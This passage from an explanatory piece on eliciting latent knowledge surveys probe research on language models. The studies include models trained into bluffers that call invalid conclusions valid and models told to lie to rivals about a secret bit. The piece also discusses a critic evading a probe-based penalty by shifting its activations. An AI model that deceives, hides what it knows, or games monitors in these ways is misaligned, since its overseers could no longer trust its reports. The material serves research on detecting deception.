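To apply the penalty, developers have to know which situations the predictor represents as similar. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest translation would change abruptly between two nearly identical internal states. The penalty could then be larger for the honest reporter than for the simulator. With traffic, developers have an external measure of similarity, requests per second, so the traffic version of the penalty may be more practical than the general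 one.

### Reading knowledge with probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates something that the model may not have said. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the network, the score is

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

and training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score separates labelled examples. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which aims to detect sabotage and deception, work in essentially this way at six layers. The language model itself does not change. Researchers fit the probes on examples that they have labelled as false or not.

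Bottman and Oblomkov provide unusually direct evidence that a model can retain knowledge it no longer reports. Before rewarding their model on the logic task, they fitted a probe that distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones. They then applied the same probe to ten models that training had turned into bluffers, which almost always labeled a conclusion valid whether or not it was.

The researchers measured the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so the bluffers' activations still separated the two kinds of problem.

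This resembles the "knowledge without reports" result in the direct test described earlier, although these false answers were checkable and the researchers had deliberately rewarded them. Training had also shifted the activations, so with its original cutoff the probe classified between 55% and 98% of the false conclusions as true. An overseer who used the probe without adjusting it would often have accepted false conclusions. To move the cutoff, the overseer would need some new examples with known answers.

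*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies a more basic problem, almost exactly the one ELK describes. The researchers gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, and told them to report it truthfully to an ally and reversed to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the task prescribes, because the two are always the same. If the probe had picked up the prescribed answer, it would rank the true bit backwards in conversations with rivals, where the two are opposites.

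When tested outside the setting used to fit them, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.376 across four models, which is worse than guessing. Probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 at the final layer, even for a model trained with a reward to lie to rivals every time. The truth could still be decoded, but the researchers needed labelled lies to do it. They caution that their result concerns what a probe can decode, which may differ from what the model believes or uses.

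Other recent results depend just as much on the examples used for fitting. *Rift* (2026) fitted a probe on a small model's true and false statements about one subject (geography, science or history), and the probe worked perfectly on the other two. But the lies shared a template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned that template instead of a general way to detect lies.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Probes with ordinary training were fragile and seemed to do worse on larger models. After Kumar added training examples in varied styles, the average AUROC on styles the probes had not seen rose to between 0.979 and 0.983 for both a small and a large model. Kumar concludes that the earlier failures came from narrow training data, not from a built-in limit of linear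 probes.

Better examples can therefore make probes much more reliable. Developers could run a probe alongside the critic to alert the overseer when the critic's activations suggest a flaw that its critique does not mention. They could also base part of the reward on the probe, penalising the critic for such omissions. This second use is riskier, because the critic could avoid the penalty by changing its activations instead of its critique. ARC's scrambled simulator is an extreme example of this.

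To fit a probe for flaws like the one in Critique B, developers would need patches they knew to be fragile or sturdy. They could get some by simulating heavy traffic, then use the probe on patches too large to simulate. The examples would have to include patches that fail even though any reviewer would approve them, and patches that work even though a reviewer would object. Otherwise, the probe might measure the critic's prediction of a reviewer's opinion instead of the patch's fragility. Developers have no such examples for a kind of flaw that nobody has ever confirmed.
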